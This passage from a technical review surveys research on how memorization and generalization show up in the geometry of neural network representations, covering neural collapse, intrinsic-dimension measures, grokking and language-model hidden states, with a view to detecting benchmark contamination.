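When training of an image classifier continues well after it has stopped making errors on its training data, the last-layer vectors of all training images in a class converge towards a single point. Researchers call this neural collapse. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) explains it by treating the last-layer vectors as free variables, as if the earlier layers could send any image anywhere. With $K$ classes of $n$ images each, training then minimizes

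$$\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(W h_{k,i} + b,\, y_k) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2$$

where $h_{k,i}$ is the vector of image $i$ in class $k$, $H$ collects all these vectors, $W$ and $b$ are the final layer's parameters, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error. If the vectors have at least $K$ coordinates, every global minimum satisfies

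$$h_{k,i} = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_W}{\lambda_H\, n}}\; w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the final layer's weight vector for class $k$. The right-hand side does not depend on $i$, so all images in a class share one vector. The $K$ class vectors have equal lengths and equal angles between them. Ten classes therefore spread over nine directions equally, which gives a participation ratio and an effective rank of 9.

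This problem does not include the images, so its solution is the same for correct and random labels. The paper tests this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by replacing every label with a random one. Sufficiently large networks memorized all the labels. Although there was no rule to learn, the last-layer vectors of their training images collapsed, with each class shrinking towards a point. With correct labels, three training algorithms all produced collapse, but the networks differed notably in test accuracy.

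Neural collapse can also accompany generalization. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) prove that collapse and near-zero test error occur together in a three-layer network when the classes are well separated. A low last-layer dimension on training items is therefore compatible with either memorization or generalization.

Memorization can also have the opposite effect. *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) found that when some training labels are wrong, memorizing them makes the last-layer representations of each class spread out. The paper's explanation involves a network with limited capacity, which cannot map every image to an arbitrary point. This fits the random-label experiment, where collapse was more severe in wider networks.

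*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) randomly splits each CIFAR-10 class into two labels. Nothing visible distinguishes the halves, so the network has to memorize which half each image belongs to. Late in training, the last-layer vectors formed 20 clusters. Memorization here adds directions between clusters, since 20 clusters can span up to 19 directions, while one cluster for each of the 10 original classes could span at most nine.

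A network can retain an item's identity after it has learned the item's class. In *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024), a single linear layer could fit random labels using the features of a classifier trained on the true labels, so those features must still have contained information about individual images.

The collapse theorem does not apply directly to language models, because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens, usually more than the number of dimensions in their vectors. It may be more relevant to a model fine-tuned on a multiple-choice test with four answer letters. Even then, tight clusters would show that the model fits the answers, but not how it arrived at them.

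### The manifold memorization hypothesis

Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, start instead from the set of images that a model can generate. An image with $d$ pixel values is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and realistic images occupy a thin surface in that space. The local intrinsic dimension at an image is the number of independent ways the image can change while staying on the surface.

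The manifold memorization hypothesis uses two local intrinsic dimensions at each image $x$. $\text{LID}_*(x)$ is the dimension of the true data's surface at $x$, and $\text{LID}_\theta(x)$ is the dimension of the surface that the model has learned. The hypothesis is that a model memorizes $x$ when its learned surface contains $x$ but has too few dimensions there.

| Learned and true dimension | Interpretation | Example |
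|---|---|---|
| Learned is lower | Overfitting-driven memorization | The model copies one photograph of a car, although many variations would be realistic |
| Equal, both low | Data-driven memorization | A prompt names a famous artwork, and only one picture fits |
| Equal, both high | No memorization | The model produces varied new images |
| Model fits the data badly | None; the dimensions are uninformative | Generated images lie away from the true surface |

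The gap between the two dimensions translates into probability. Since the probability within a small radius $r$ scales as $r^k$ in $k$ dimensions, the model's probability near $x$ exceeds the true one, up to a constant, by a factor of

$$r^{\,\text{LID}_\theta(x) - \text{LID}_*(x)}$$

If the learned dimension is 1 and the true dimension is 2, the factor is about 100 at $r = 0.01$ and grows without limit as $r$ shrinks, so the model will generate near-copies of $x$ far too often. In data-driven memorization the exponent is zero, so even a perfect model can reproduce the image, and comparing likelihoods on training and test data will not reveal the memorization.

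Duplicated items, which matter most for contamination, fall into the data-driven category. Ross and colleagues prove that when training examples are independent draws, exact duplicates can occur only at points where the true dimension is zero. A model that reproduces a test item after seeing 50 copies is therefore fitting its training distribution correctly. An auditor who estimated the true dimension from the contaminated data would find no gap between it and the model's dimension, so the estimate has to come from data that exclude the leaked items.

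### Experiments on image generators

Ross and colleagues first trained a model on 100 points drawn from a circle and its centre, where the true dimension was known to be 1 on the circle and 0 at the centre. One point lay alone on a sparse stretch of the circle. The model produced near-copies of that point, with an estimated dimension near 0 rather than 1, which is overfitting. It also produced copies of the centre, where 0 was correct.

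They then generated 50,000 images from each of two models trained on CIFAR-10 and hand-labelled the ones that most resembled a training image. The learned dimension was generally lower for memorized images. For exact copies, the true dimension was also low, which suggests data-driven memorization. Images that copied only a layout or an object had an ordinary true dimension but a lower learned one, as expected from overfitting.

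The two groups overlapped because simple images have a low dimension even when the model has not memorized them. Dividing the dimension by the size of the compressed image file, a rough measure of complexity, improved the separation slightly.

In Stable Diffusion v1.5, a large text-to-image model, the learned dimension was lower for 86 images known to be memorized than for about 4,250 others. Image complexity probably does not explain the difference, since the comparison set included simple game artwork with a higher dimension than the memorized images. However, no estimator of the true dimension works at this scale, so Ross and colleagues could not tell whether the memorization came from overfitting or from duplicated training data.

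### Jacobian effective rank

*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (Jaziri, Mundt et al., 2026) presents a detector based on the same idea, but its score rises with memorization. Diffusion models generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in the current image $x_t$. The Jacobian matrix $J = \partial\epsilon/\partial x_t$ measures how much each predicted value changes when each pixel changes slightly. Its effective rank counts the directions of change in the image that affect the prediction, whereas the effective rank of a point cloud counts the directions in which the points vary.

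Near a memorized image $x^{(i)}$, the model treats $x_t$ as a scaled copy of that image plus noise, $x_t = \alpha x^{(i)} + b\epsilon$. Solving for the noise gives

$$\epsilon = \frac{x_t - \alpha x^{(i)}}{b}, \qquad J = \frac{1}{b}\,I$$

Any departure from the memorized image counts as noise, so $J$ has full rank. If the image instead lies on a surface of dimension $k$, movement along the surface is not noise, and $J$ responds equally to the other $d-k$ directions. With a response of strength $c$, the trace is $c(d-k)$ and the sum of squared entries is $c^2(d-k)$. The score, called Jacobian effective rank (JER), is therefore

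$$\text{JER} = \frac{(\text{tr}\,J)^2}{\|J\|_F^2} = d-k$$

For images of 1,024 pixels, the ideal score is 1,024 for a memorized image, an exact copy that cannot vary, and 994 for an image that can vary in 30 ways. Whether memorization raises or lowers the score depends entirely on which Jacobian is used. The model's estimate of the clean image is $(x_t - b\epsilon)/\alpha$. Its Jacobian is $(I - bJ)/\alpha$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $\epsilon$, and it is zero at the same memorized image.

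The measurement also depends on when it is taken. Partway through denoising, one direction comes to dominate $J$ and the matrix's effective rank falls, then recovers as the noise disappears. Both changes were stronger when the model was about to reproduce a training image. JER measures only at the end of denoising, which it can do in about 0.07 seconds by using one or two random probes instead of the full matrix.

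Jaziri and colleagues trained small models on 4,096 face images and tested the detectors on 1,000 generated images for each of two types of model. These are the AUCs:

| Detector | Diffusion (DDIM) | Rectified flow |
|---|---|---|
| JER | 0.956 | 0.870 |
| Normal bundle (a local dimension estimate) | 0.902 | 0.760 |
| Size of the model's correction | 0.860 | 0.783 |
| FLIPD, the estimator that Ross and colleagues used on Stable Diffusion | 0.845 | 0.720 |
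| Recovery of rank over the whole process | 0.823 | 0.912 |

At a cut-off fixed in advance, JER detected 90% of the copies from the diffusion model, with a false positive rate of 11%. For rectified flow, a related method that turns noise into images along nearly straight paths, it detected only 40%, with a false positive rate of 6.5%.

Jaziri and colleagues also found some causal evidence. When they reversed the part of each step that lay along the dominant direction, the share of memorized images from late in training fell from 51.6% to 7.6% for diffusion and from 60.2% to 8.0% for rectified flow. The geometry is therefore probably more than a by-product of copying. But the detector had to recognize generated copies, which are easier to define than membership, since a model can train on an image without ever reproducing it.

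### What would have to hold for text

Ross and colleagues note that their framework does not apply directly to language because text is discrete. Sentences cannot vary by arbitrarily small amounts, so the literal local dimension is zero for every text. A version for text would need a continuous substitute, such as the hidden states of an item and its close variants.

It would also need a baseline to take the place of the true dimension, because simple texts such as Arnold's boilerplate passage have a low dimension even without memorization. The natural baseline is an otherwise identical model that never trained on the item, and the theory would predict a lower dimension in the model that did.

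Ross and colleagues prove that conditioning on a prompt can never increase the true dimension. A good arithmetic test question allows only one answer, so the answer varies as little when a model works it out as when it recites it. Low variability in the answer is therefore poor evidence of memorization, and a useful signal would probably have to come from the states that lead up to the answer.

In an ideal diffusion model, $J$ is proportional to the curvature of the log-probability of noisy images, so its rank reflects the shape of the learned distribution. JER relies on this identity, and no general equivalent exists for the hidden states of a model that predicts the next token. A researcher could compute how a later hidden state responds to changes in an earlier one, but only experiments could show whether memorization raises or lowers the rank of that response.

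### Bounds from the path of the weights

A separate body of theory connects generalization to the dimension of the path that a network's weights trace through weight space during training. In *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021) prove a bound on the generalization error (the gap between average loss on the training data and on new data) in terms of the path's fractal dimension. A smooth curve has a fractal dimension of 1, while a jagged path that fills more of the space has a higher one.

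The proof covers the path $\mathcal{W}$ with small balls. Within each ball the loss barely changes, so it is enough to control the error at one point per ball. The number of balls grows faster for a path of higher dimension, and with more balls there are more chances for one set of weights to fit the training data by luck. For $n$ training examples and sufficiently large $n$, the largest gap along the path is, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, no more than

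$$2B\sqrt{\frac{(\dim \mathcal{W} + 1)\,\log^2(nL^2)}{n} + \frac{\log(7M/\gamma)}{n}}$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible loss, $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $M$ limits how strongly the path depends on the training data. If we ignore the second term, then with 50,000 examples and $B = L = 1$, the bound is 0.19 for a dimension of 3 and 0.29 for a dimension of 8.

These arguments concern a model's weights, not its hidden states. Each point in the cloud is the complete set of weights at one training step, so there is no layer to choose. Computing the dimension requires the weights from many successive steps and gives one number per training run, so it could not flag individual test items.

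Birdal and colleagues estimated the dimension from the last 200 to 1,000 training steps using persistent homology. For the image classifier AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, a higher dimension was associated with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. The Kendall correlation between dimension and gap, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, was 0.933, 0.357 and 0.733 at three batch sizes (the number of examples per training step).

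Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, re-examined this relationship and a later version that measures distance by changes in loss. They varied the batch size and the learning rate (the size of each training step). Each setting could separately affect the path's shape and the network's generalization. For a five-layer network on handwritten digits, the correlation between the original dimension and the generalization gap was 0.67 overall. After they controlled for learning rate, it was 0.63 at the smallest batch size but between −0.08 and 0.22 at the other five. In a seven-layer network, the correlation remained at the three smallest batch sizes. On housing prices, the loss-based version often had a strongly negative correlation with the gap, the opposite of what was predicted.

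A test of conditional independence detected no remaining link in 20 of 24 comparisons on the digits, though it detected one in most comparisons on housing prices. Failing to detect a link does not prove there is none, but the raw correlations clearly overstate the evidence.

Poor initialization is a more direct problem for the link between higher dimension and worse generalization. Tan and colleagues first trained networks to memorize random labels and then retrained them on the correct ones, which produces networks that generalize badly. If the link held, these networks should have had a higher dimension than normally initialized ones, but only AlexNet did. The dimension was lower for the five-layer network on digits and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

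The measure also failed to track the generalization gap across networks of different widths trained on CIFAR-100. As width increased, test accuracy rose, fell and rose again, a pattern known as double descent. The original dimension also showed double descent, but the generalization gap moved steadily in one direction.

Tan and colleagues studied only plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate and found no pattern that explains when the measure fails. They conjecture, among other things, that the path's dependence on the data, which $M$ represents above, dominates the bound. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If 1,000 memorized random labels can be recovered from the path, $M$ is about $2^{1000}$ or more, and its logarithm is at least 693. In the example with dimension 3, the dimension term is 468 before division by $n$. Memorization can therefore loosen the bound substantially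 while the dimension stays the same.

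## Experiments that train networks to memorize or to generalize

In theory, memorization could either raise or lower dimension, so researchers have measured its effect in networks whose memorization they control. Some train a network on labels with no pattern, which it can only memorize. Others use tasks on which a network moves from memorizing to generalizing, or back, as training continues.

### Shuffled labels

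In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after shuffling the labels of half the training images. Training lasted 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) or until the network gave more than 99% of the training images their assigned label. The main measurements come from VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers that detect local patterns in an image and three final layers that combine those patterns.

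Stephenson and colleagues represented each class at each layer as a point cloud made of the vectors of 50 images. They grouped the images with shuffled labels once by the random label that the network trained on and once by the true label. For both groupings, and for the correctly labelled training images and the test images, they computed the radius and dimension of the point clouds and their manifold capacity, which is high when flat boundaries can easily separate the classes.

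At the epoch with the highest test accuracy, the network had not yet memorized the random labels. Images grouped by random label had a capacity of about 0.04 at every layer. This is the minimum, 2/50, because a single point has a capacity of 2 and a class of 50 unrelated points counts as 50 single points. When the same images were grouped by true label, the groups became easier to separate with each layer, and their radius and dimension fell, much as for the test images. The network also gave many of these images their true label, although it was being trained on the wrong one.

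By the end of training, clouds grouped by random label had a much higher capacity and a smaller radius and dimension in the last few convolutional layers, while capacity for the true labels had dropped there. The early layers hardly changed. Memorization therefore lowered dimension only in late layers and only for classes defined by the memorized labels. Both groupings contain the same vectors, so whether capacity rose or fell depended on which labels the experimenters used to group them. A leaked test item usually comes with its correct answer, so its memorized and true labels match and an auditor can't look for this contrast.

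The closest parallel to contamination is the comparison between correctly labelled training images and test images. After memorization, the two sets differed only in late layers, where the training images were easier to separate by class. But the network also classified the training images more accurately. Capacity measures how well classes separate, so this difference may mostly reflect the gap in accuracy.

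Overfitting coincided with a higher dimension for unseen images. Stephenson and colleagues trained another classifier, ResNet-18, at many widths with 10% of the labels shuffled. Test accuracy was poor where the dimension of the test-image classes was high. As width increased, that dimension fell, rose and fell again, while the radius of the classes showed no such reversal.

### Resetting late layers

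If late layers store the random labels, undoing the training of those layers should restore generalization. Stephenson and colleagues reset one layer of the fully trained VGG-16 at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch, leaving the others unchanged. Resetting the last convolutional layer raised test accuracy to more than 90% of the best accuracy reached early in training, even though the three layers after it kept their final weights. Resetting early layers had no such benefit. In ResNet-18, resetting the final layer worked best when they used its weights from before any training. These results are better evidence for where memorization happens than the geometry alone, because the experiment changes the network and measures the effect on generalization.

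Stephenson and colleagues' explanation for the timing is less likely to apply to leaked test items. Correctly labelled images of a class share features, so early in training they push the weights in similar directions and their effects add up, whereas images with random labels push in unrelated directions and their effects mostly cancel out. A leaked item with a correct answer shares features with other items, so its effect should not cancel out early in training. Storing the item separately in late layers may also be less necessary.

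### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described and named grokking, in which a small network generalizes long after memorizing its training data. The usual task is modular arithmetic. In addition modulo 197, for example, 155 + 88 is 46, because 243 − 197 = 46. A network trains on a fraction of all possible sums and soon gets every one right, but does no better than chance on the rest. Thousands of steps later, its accuracy on unseen sums rises to nearly 100%, while its training accuracy remains perfect.

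Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022), in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, trained 16 two-layer transformers on modular division. They varied the amount of training data and the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They used the TwoNN estimator to measure the intrinsic dimension of the last layer's outputs on validation items, which the network had not trained on. The dimension dropped suddenly when validation accuracy rose. Its lowest value averaged 8.53 in networks that generalized within 40,000 steps and 16.16 in those that did not. In some runs with little training data, the dimension spiked as generalization began, then fell below its earlier level.

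*Less is More* reports a similar result for addition modulo 197, using training items instead of validation items. The local estimates used neighbourhoods of 64 in a cloud of 3,000 last-layer token vectors. The mean local dimension rose during the first few thousand steps, when the network was memorizing. With enough training data, the dimension then fell as validation accuracy began to rise. With only 10% or 15% of the sums to train on, the network did not generalize within 60,000 steps, and the dimension stayed mostly flat after its initial rise. Sample size cannot explain the difference, because even the 10% setting includes about 3,900 sums of four tokens each, more than enough to supply 3,000 vectors.

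In that experiment, local dimension drops just as validation accuracy starts to rise. The drop can therefore be used to detect generalization from the training items alone, but it gives little advance warning of grokking, despite the word "predict" in the title of the paper's section on it.

### Does compression cause generalization?

Three more recent studies differ on timing. *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) measured the participation ratio of hidden states in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, simple networks without attention). *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) and *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) measured the effective rank of weight matrices, which describes the network's parameters rather than a point cloud.

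| Study | What fell | When, relative to generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Dimension of validation items, last layer | About the same time |
| *Less is More* | Local dimension of training tokens, last layer | About the same time |
| Kazanskii | Participation ratio of hidden states, deepest hidden layer | Halved about 264,000 steps before |
| Mehendale and Chopra | Effective rank of a transformer's weights | Fell fastest about 900 steps after |
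| Truong | Effective rank of the input-embedding weights | Settled at least 10,000 steps after |

Some of this disagreement comes from definitions. Kazanskii dates the collapse to the first step at which the participation ratio is below half its initial value. This happened at about 19,000 steps, while the network generalized at about 283,000. The ratio also dropped sharply close to generalization, so a lower threshold would have given a much later date. Truong instead dates the collapse to when the rank is near its final level. Architecture also matters, since adding layer normalization, which rescales each hidden-state vector, reduced the share of compression that was complete at generalization from 87% to 25%.

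Mehendale and Chopra trained transformers on addition modulo 97. All of them memorized their training data within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to generalize, which separates the two particularly well. The fall in rank followed generalization across this whole range. Rank fell by about 60% in networks that generalized and by 15% to 23% in those that only memorized. A network can generalize before its weights compress. In an MLP, effective rank was still near its maximum when test accuracy reached 95%, and began to fall about 6,000 steps later.

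Timing alone cannot show cause, so Kazanskii also forced hidden states to compress. The method adds a penalty to the training objective for each hidden layer:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{j > d^*} \mu_j$$

Here $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along the principal axes of the layer's hidden states, $d^*$ is a target dimension and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes all but the largest $d^*$ variances towards zero. In MLPs, the penalty started after 2,000 steps to give the network time to fit the training data.

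On modular addition, the penalty reduced the average time to generalization from 362,100 steps to 6,900, a speed-up of about 52 times. In transformers, the best settings gave speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times across three tasks. This shows that intervening on geometry can change when a network generalizes, but there are several reasons to doubt that low dimension itself is responsible:

- Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, with no geometric penalty, already reduced the average to 27,200 steps, although this varied a lot between runs.
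- In the MLPs, target dimensions of 16 and 64 worked equally well, at about 7,000 steps.
- A network can also lower the penalty by shrinking all its hidden states, which leaves the participation ratio unchanged.
- In transformers twice as wide as the default, all five runs generalized without the penalty and only two with it. At four times the width, only one of five did.

Kazanskii tuned the penalty for the narrower transformer, so better settings might help the wider ones. Kazanskii also acknowledges that the experiments do not show that dimension is the only cause.

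Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of a weight matrix by writing it as the product of two thinner matrices, and found no benefit. This factorization changes training even when it does not limit the rank, so they compared each limited network with one that used a full-rank product. Limiting a transformer's MLP input matrix to rank 32, 24 or 16 never made generalization earlier on average, although the finished solution needed at most 13 directions. Limiting the embedding matrix stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalizing. A comparison with the unfactorized network would have wrongly suggested that low rank speeds up generalization.

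The results of the two interventions do not directly contradict each other, because hidden states can have a low dimension without low-rank weights if a layer's input varies in only a few directions. But the control experiment shows that causal claims need stronger evidence. An equivalent control for Kazanskii's penalty would shrink the variance in all directions equally. Weight decay, the closest method tested, achieved most of the speed-up.

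Weight decay could also explain why compression and generalization occur together. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained MLPs in 384 configurations and fitted a formula for the time to generalization $T$ in the 297 runs that got there:

$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\, D^{-2.04}\, \eta^{-0.50}\, \lambda^{-0.64}$$

where $H$ is width, $D$ is the fraction of the data used for training, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is now the weight decay. Doubling the data cuts the time to about a quarter, and doubling the weight decay cuts it by about 36%. In the 14 runs examined that had a clear delay, the overall size of the weights at generalization was a median of 0.42 times its size at memorization. Weight decay thus shrinks the weights and brings generalization forward. It could lower the dimension of hidden states as a side effect.

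Brown and colleagues found this effect in image classifiers, where it did not always help generalization. They trained ResNet-18 networks on two sets of photographs with different amounts of weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Increasing either one lowered the dimension of the validation images' last-layer vectors. Validation accuracy improved up to a point, then fell, while last-layer dimension kept falling and training accuracy stayed near-perfect. The dimension in an early layer also fell, which suggests that the networks were extracting fewer useful features. Of two models with the same training accuracy, the one with the lower last-layer dimension can therefore generalize worse.

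Compression usually accompanies generalization in these small tasks, but networks can generalize without compressing first, and compression alone is not enough to produce generalization. Some measures with similar names do not fall as a network learns. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) reports a "dimension" that rises from 0.90 to 1.20 during learning, but it describes how far large weight updates spread as networks get bigger. The paper's main task has only four cases, all used for both training and testing, so it cannot separate memorization from generalization.

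### Overfitting during fine-tuning

*Less is More* also tracks a language model through the opposite change, from generalizing to overfitting. The experimenters trained a BERT-based classifier to assign one of seven emotions to each utterance in a dialogue. After every epoch, they computed the mean local dimension of 60,000 tokens in BERT's last layer. This mean fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 in the first epoch, then rose to about 8 by the end of training. Validation loss rose strongly after the first epoch, a standard sign of overfitting.

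The accuracy results were more mixed. The weighted F1 score, which gives common emotions more weight, declined after the second epoch. The macro F1 score, which counts all emotions equally, rose and then levelled off after about three epochs. The classifier may have been memorizing examples of rare emotions, as the paper suggests, or getting better at recognizing them while getting worse at recognizing common ones.

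In a second dialogue task, a model learned to track what a user wants from a booking assistant. Its validation loss was lowest after 7,500 batches, but its accuracy kept improving and its local dimension kept falling until both levelled off at around 25,000 batches. Dimension was a better guide than loss here to whether training was still useful. However, the evidence linking a rising dimension to overfitting during fine-tuning comes mainly from four training runs on the emotion task.

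The more serious problem for a contamination audit is that the dimension curves looked much the same on the training, validation and test portions of each dataset. The rise after the first epoch reflected a change in the model and did not separate the utterances it had trained on from those it had not. *Less is More* found that fine-tuning RoBERTa also lowered the dimension of unseen dialogues from the same collection, by 1.19 standard deviations, while the difference for Reddit comments and Wikipedia text was 0.1 or less. A fall in dimension was therefore a sign that the model had adapted to a kind of text, and an auditor could see the same fall in a model that had trained on similar questions but never on the test itself.

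### The space between learned categories

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) studied how small transformers respond to vectors that lie between those of real words. They invented a language of 250 words in five categories of 50, called M, N, P, Q and U. An M word is always followed by an N word, and a P word is always followed by a Q word. U words are filler. Each of the 5,000 possible MN and PQ pairs appears in exactly one sequence. The models were trained on 80% of the sequences, so they needed some knowledge of the categories to complete the pairs they had not seen.

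The point cloud here consists of input embeddings, the vectors that words have before the first layer. Wang and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all M words to get a centre $M_c$, did the same for P words to get $P_c$, and drew a line between the two:

$$x(t) = (1-t)\,M_c + t\,P_c, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

They inserted each of 200 points along this line into sequences of filler words, as if it were a word. They then summed the probabilities the model gave to all N words in the next position, and did the same for all Q words. If the model has learned only about individual words, these artificial vectors should produce no sensible prediction. If it treats M and P as regions of the space, its prediction should change smoothly from N to Q along the line.

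| Layers | Numbers per embedding | Training steps | Smooth change appears by | State later in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5,000 | Step 550 | Stable |
| 4 | 32 | 500,000 | Step 400 | Weaker but still present |
| 4 | 128 | 500,000 | Step 300 | Gone |

The largest model eventually gave N words little probability even at the centre of the M category. For real M words in unseen pairs, it still favoured N words, but less strongly than before. Wang and colleagues conclude that training first shapes the whole space, including its empty parts, and later adjusts only the areas around individual words.

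The smallest model trained for only a hundredth as long as the others, so differences between the models may not be due to size alone. The test may also be harder to pass in a space with more dimensions. In 128 dimensions, 50 word vectors can all be at right angles to one another. If each has length 1, their average has length 0.14 and lies 0.99 away from every word. A model could then fail at the centre because no words are nearby, even if it still treated all M words alike. The weaker predictions for real words are better evidence than this test that generalization declined.

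### Measuring memorization in bits

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues measured memorization from the model's probabilities. The language has 60 words in six categories of ten, and every sentence follows the pattern ABCDE with a U word at either the beginning or the end. The information in a sentence $x$ is $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, so a sentence that the model considers likely contains few bits. A model that knows nothing gives every word the same probability at each of the six positions, which comes to

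$$6\log_2 60 \approx 35.44 \text{ bits}$$

A model that knows the grammar but not which sentences were in the training data needs one bit for the position of U and $\log_2 10$ bits for each word:

$$1 + 6\log_2 10 \approx 20.93 \text{ bits}$$

The difference is −14.51 bits, which is the best average score a model can get from knowing the grammar alone. If training sentences score below this, the model must have stored something about which word combinations it saw. Natural text has no such reference score.

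The training data contained a million sentences, half of those the grammar allows. A model that memorized exactly this set and assigned no probability to anything else would need $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.93$ bits per sentence, for a score of −15.51. Memorization can therefore improve the average score on training sentences by at most one bit, but it can lower the score on unseen sentences without limit.

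Wang and colleagues trained three models for a million steps, with one, two and four layers and hidden states of 8, 32 and 64 numbers. Early on, scores for training and unseen sentences fell together towards −14.51 in all three models. Both scores stayed close to that level in the smallest model. In the medium model, the score for training sentences dropped below it while the score for unseen sentences gradually rose above it. The gap was much wider in the largest model. They also compared each sampled unseen sentence with 1,024 training sentences. At the start, about 50% of the training sentences were more probable than the unseen one, as expected without memorization. This share rose to about 88% in the medium model and nearly 100% in the largest. The main results held in all three repetitions, which used different data splits and starting weights.

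Morris and colleagues proposed that language models first memorize individual examples and begin to generalize when their capacity is full. In the grammar experiment the model generalized first, but the design favours this order. One pass through the training data takes about 7,800 steps, so early in training the model sees no complete sentence twice, though it does see the same five-word core with different U words. Generalization also came before memorization in the shuffled-label experiment, while in grokking memorization comes first. A model's stage of training is therefore not enough to tell whether it relies on memorization or generalization.

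### From small networks to finished language models

The grokking networks learn a single operation with fewer than 40,000 possible questions, and the grammar models have at most four layers and a vocabulary of 250 words. A large language model learns a great many regularities at once, and a benchmark is a tiny part of its training data. The effect of a few hundred leaked items might be too small to show up in measures that average over thousands of points.

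Memorization was also far more complete in these experiments than it is likely to be after a leak. The image classifiers had to fit random labels for half of their training images, and the larger models in the word-pair experiment went through their data 4,000 times. A language model may be trained on a leaked question only a few times and may be able to answer it without having memorized it. None of these experiments includes items that a network has partly memorized and could also solve, which is probably the most common case in a real benchmark.

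Whether memorization raised or lowered dimension also depended on the point cloud measured. Memorization lowered the dimension of images that shared a shuffled label, but in *Less is More* the local dimension of a whole dataset's tokens rose while networks memorized sums and while the emotion classifier overfitted. A cut-off based on one kind of cloud could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion when applied to the other.

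Most of the signals are changes during training, which someone with only the finished model cannot see. The emotion classifier ended with a local dimension of about 8, but it must also have passed through 8 in the first epoch, when the dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25. The same value occurred both while the model was improving and after it had begun to overfit. In Truong's modular arithmetic example, two networks with slightly different limits on the size of their weights had effective ranks of about 46 and 48 when they reached the accuracy threshold for grokking. With further training, one stayed at around 42 and never fully generalized, while the other fell to about 12.

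## Observations of trained language models

Researchers have found correlations between the geometry of hidden states in ordinary language models and which texts a model recites, how far its training has progressed, how it learned a task and what kind of question it is answering. These correlations are not enough for a contamination detector, which needs a measure that differs between seen and unseen items that are otherwise alike.

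### Simple texts are easier to recite

Arnold studied whether language models are more likely to memorize texts of low intrinsic dimension. All 1,000 texts were in the GPT-Neo models' training data, a public collection called the Pile. Arnold gave the start of each text to four GPT-Neo models, with about 0.1, 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters. A text counted as memorized if the model, choosing the most likely token at each step, reproduced the rest exactly. Arnold estimated each text's intrinsic dimension by applying TwoNN to BERT's vectors for its 150 tokens.

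Memorization rose with model size and with the number of exact copies in the Pile. Its relationship with dimension depended on both:

| Exact copies in the training data | Larger models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Less memorization at higher dimension | Less memorization at higher dimension |
| 10 to 99 | The same, but weaker | Slightly more memorization at higher dimension |
| 100 to 999 | Almost no relationship | Almost no relationship |

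Arnold suggests that small models reverse the trend because they cannot compress complex texts and end up storing them instead. The reversal is slight, though, and is based on little data. Arnold sorted the texts into 25 bins by dimension, so if the 1,000 texts were split evenly among the three bands, each band would average about 13 texts per bin.

The larger problem for a detector is that the dimension comes from BERT, so it would be the same whether or not GPT-Neo had seen the text. It could still help an auditor guess which leaked items a model is most likely to reproduce from memory, because it measures the text's complexity.

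Even the link between simplicity and memorization is uncertain. Boilerplate tends to appear online in many slightly different versions, and Arnold counted only exact copies. A privacy policy and a travel article may each have five exact copies, but the policy may also have hundreds of near-copies while the article has none. Liu and colleagues found that near-copies can be enough for a model to complete a text.

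### Expansion and compression during pretraining

Li and colleagues measured the hidden states of checkpoints from different stages of pretraining in two open model families, Pythia and OLMo-2. They always built the point cloud from the last-layer, last-token vectors of the same 15,000 web texts, so any change in geometry came from the model.

Effective rank collapsed during a short warm-up, while the learning rate was still increasing. It then grew two- to threefold, and later fell as variance concentrated on the leading axes. The decay rate $\alpha$ moved in the opposite direction in each of these three phases. OLMo-2 7B appeared to go through further expansion and compression late in training. The prediction error fell almost steadily throughout and did not reflect these phases.

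To connect the phases to memorization, Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models with an "∞-gram" model, which finds the longest ending of the preceding text that occurs in the training data and counts which tokens followed it. For example, if "the capital of Australia is" occurs 40 times and "Canberra" follows 30 times, the ∞-gram model gives "Canberra" a probability of 75%. The memorization score is the rank correlation between a Pythia model's probabilities and the ∞-gram model's on trivia questions from TriviaQA. This score rose while effective rank expanded, peaked towards the end of that phase, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

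The evidence does not support equating expansion with memorization and compression with generalization. The ∞-gram model relied mostly on short and medium-length phrases, so a high score shows that a language model has learned which words tend to follow others, which also helps it predict unseen text. It does not show that the model has stored particular examples.

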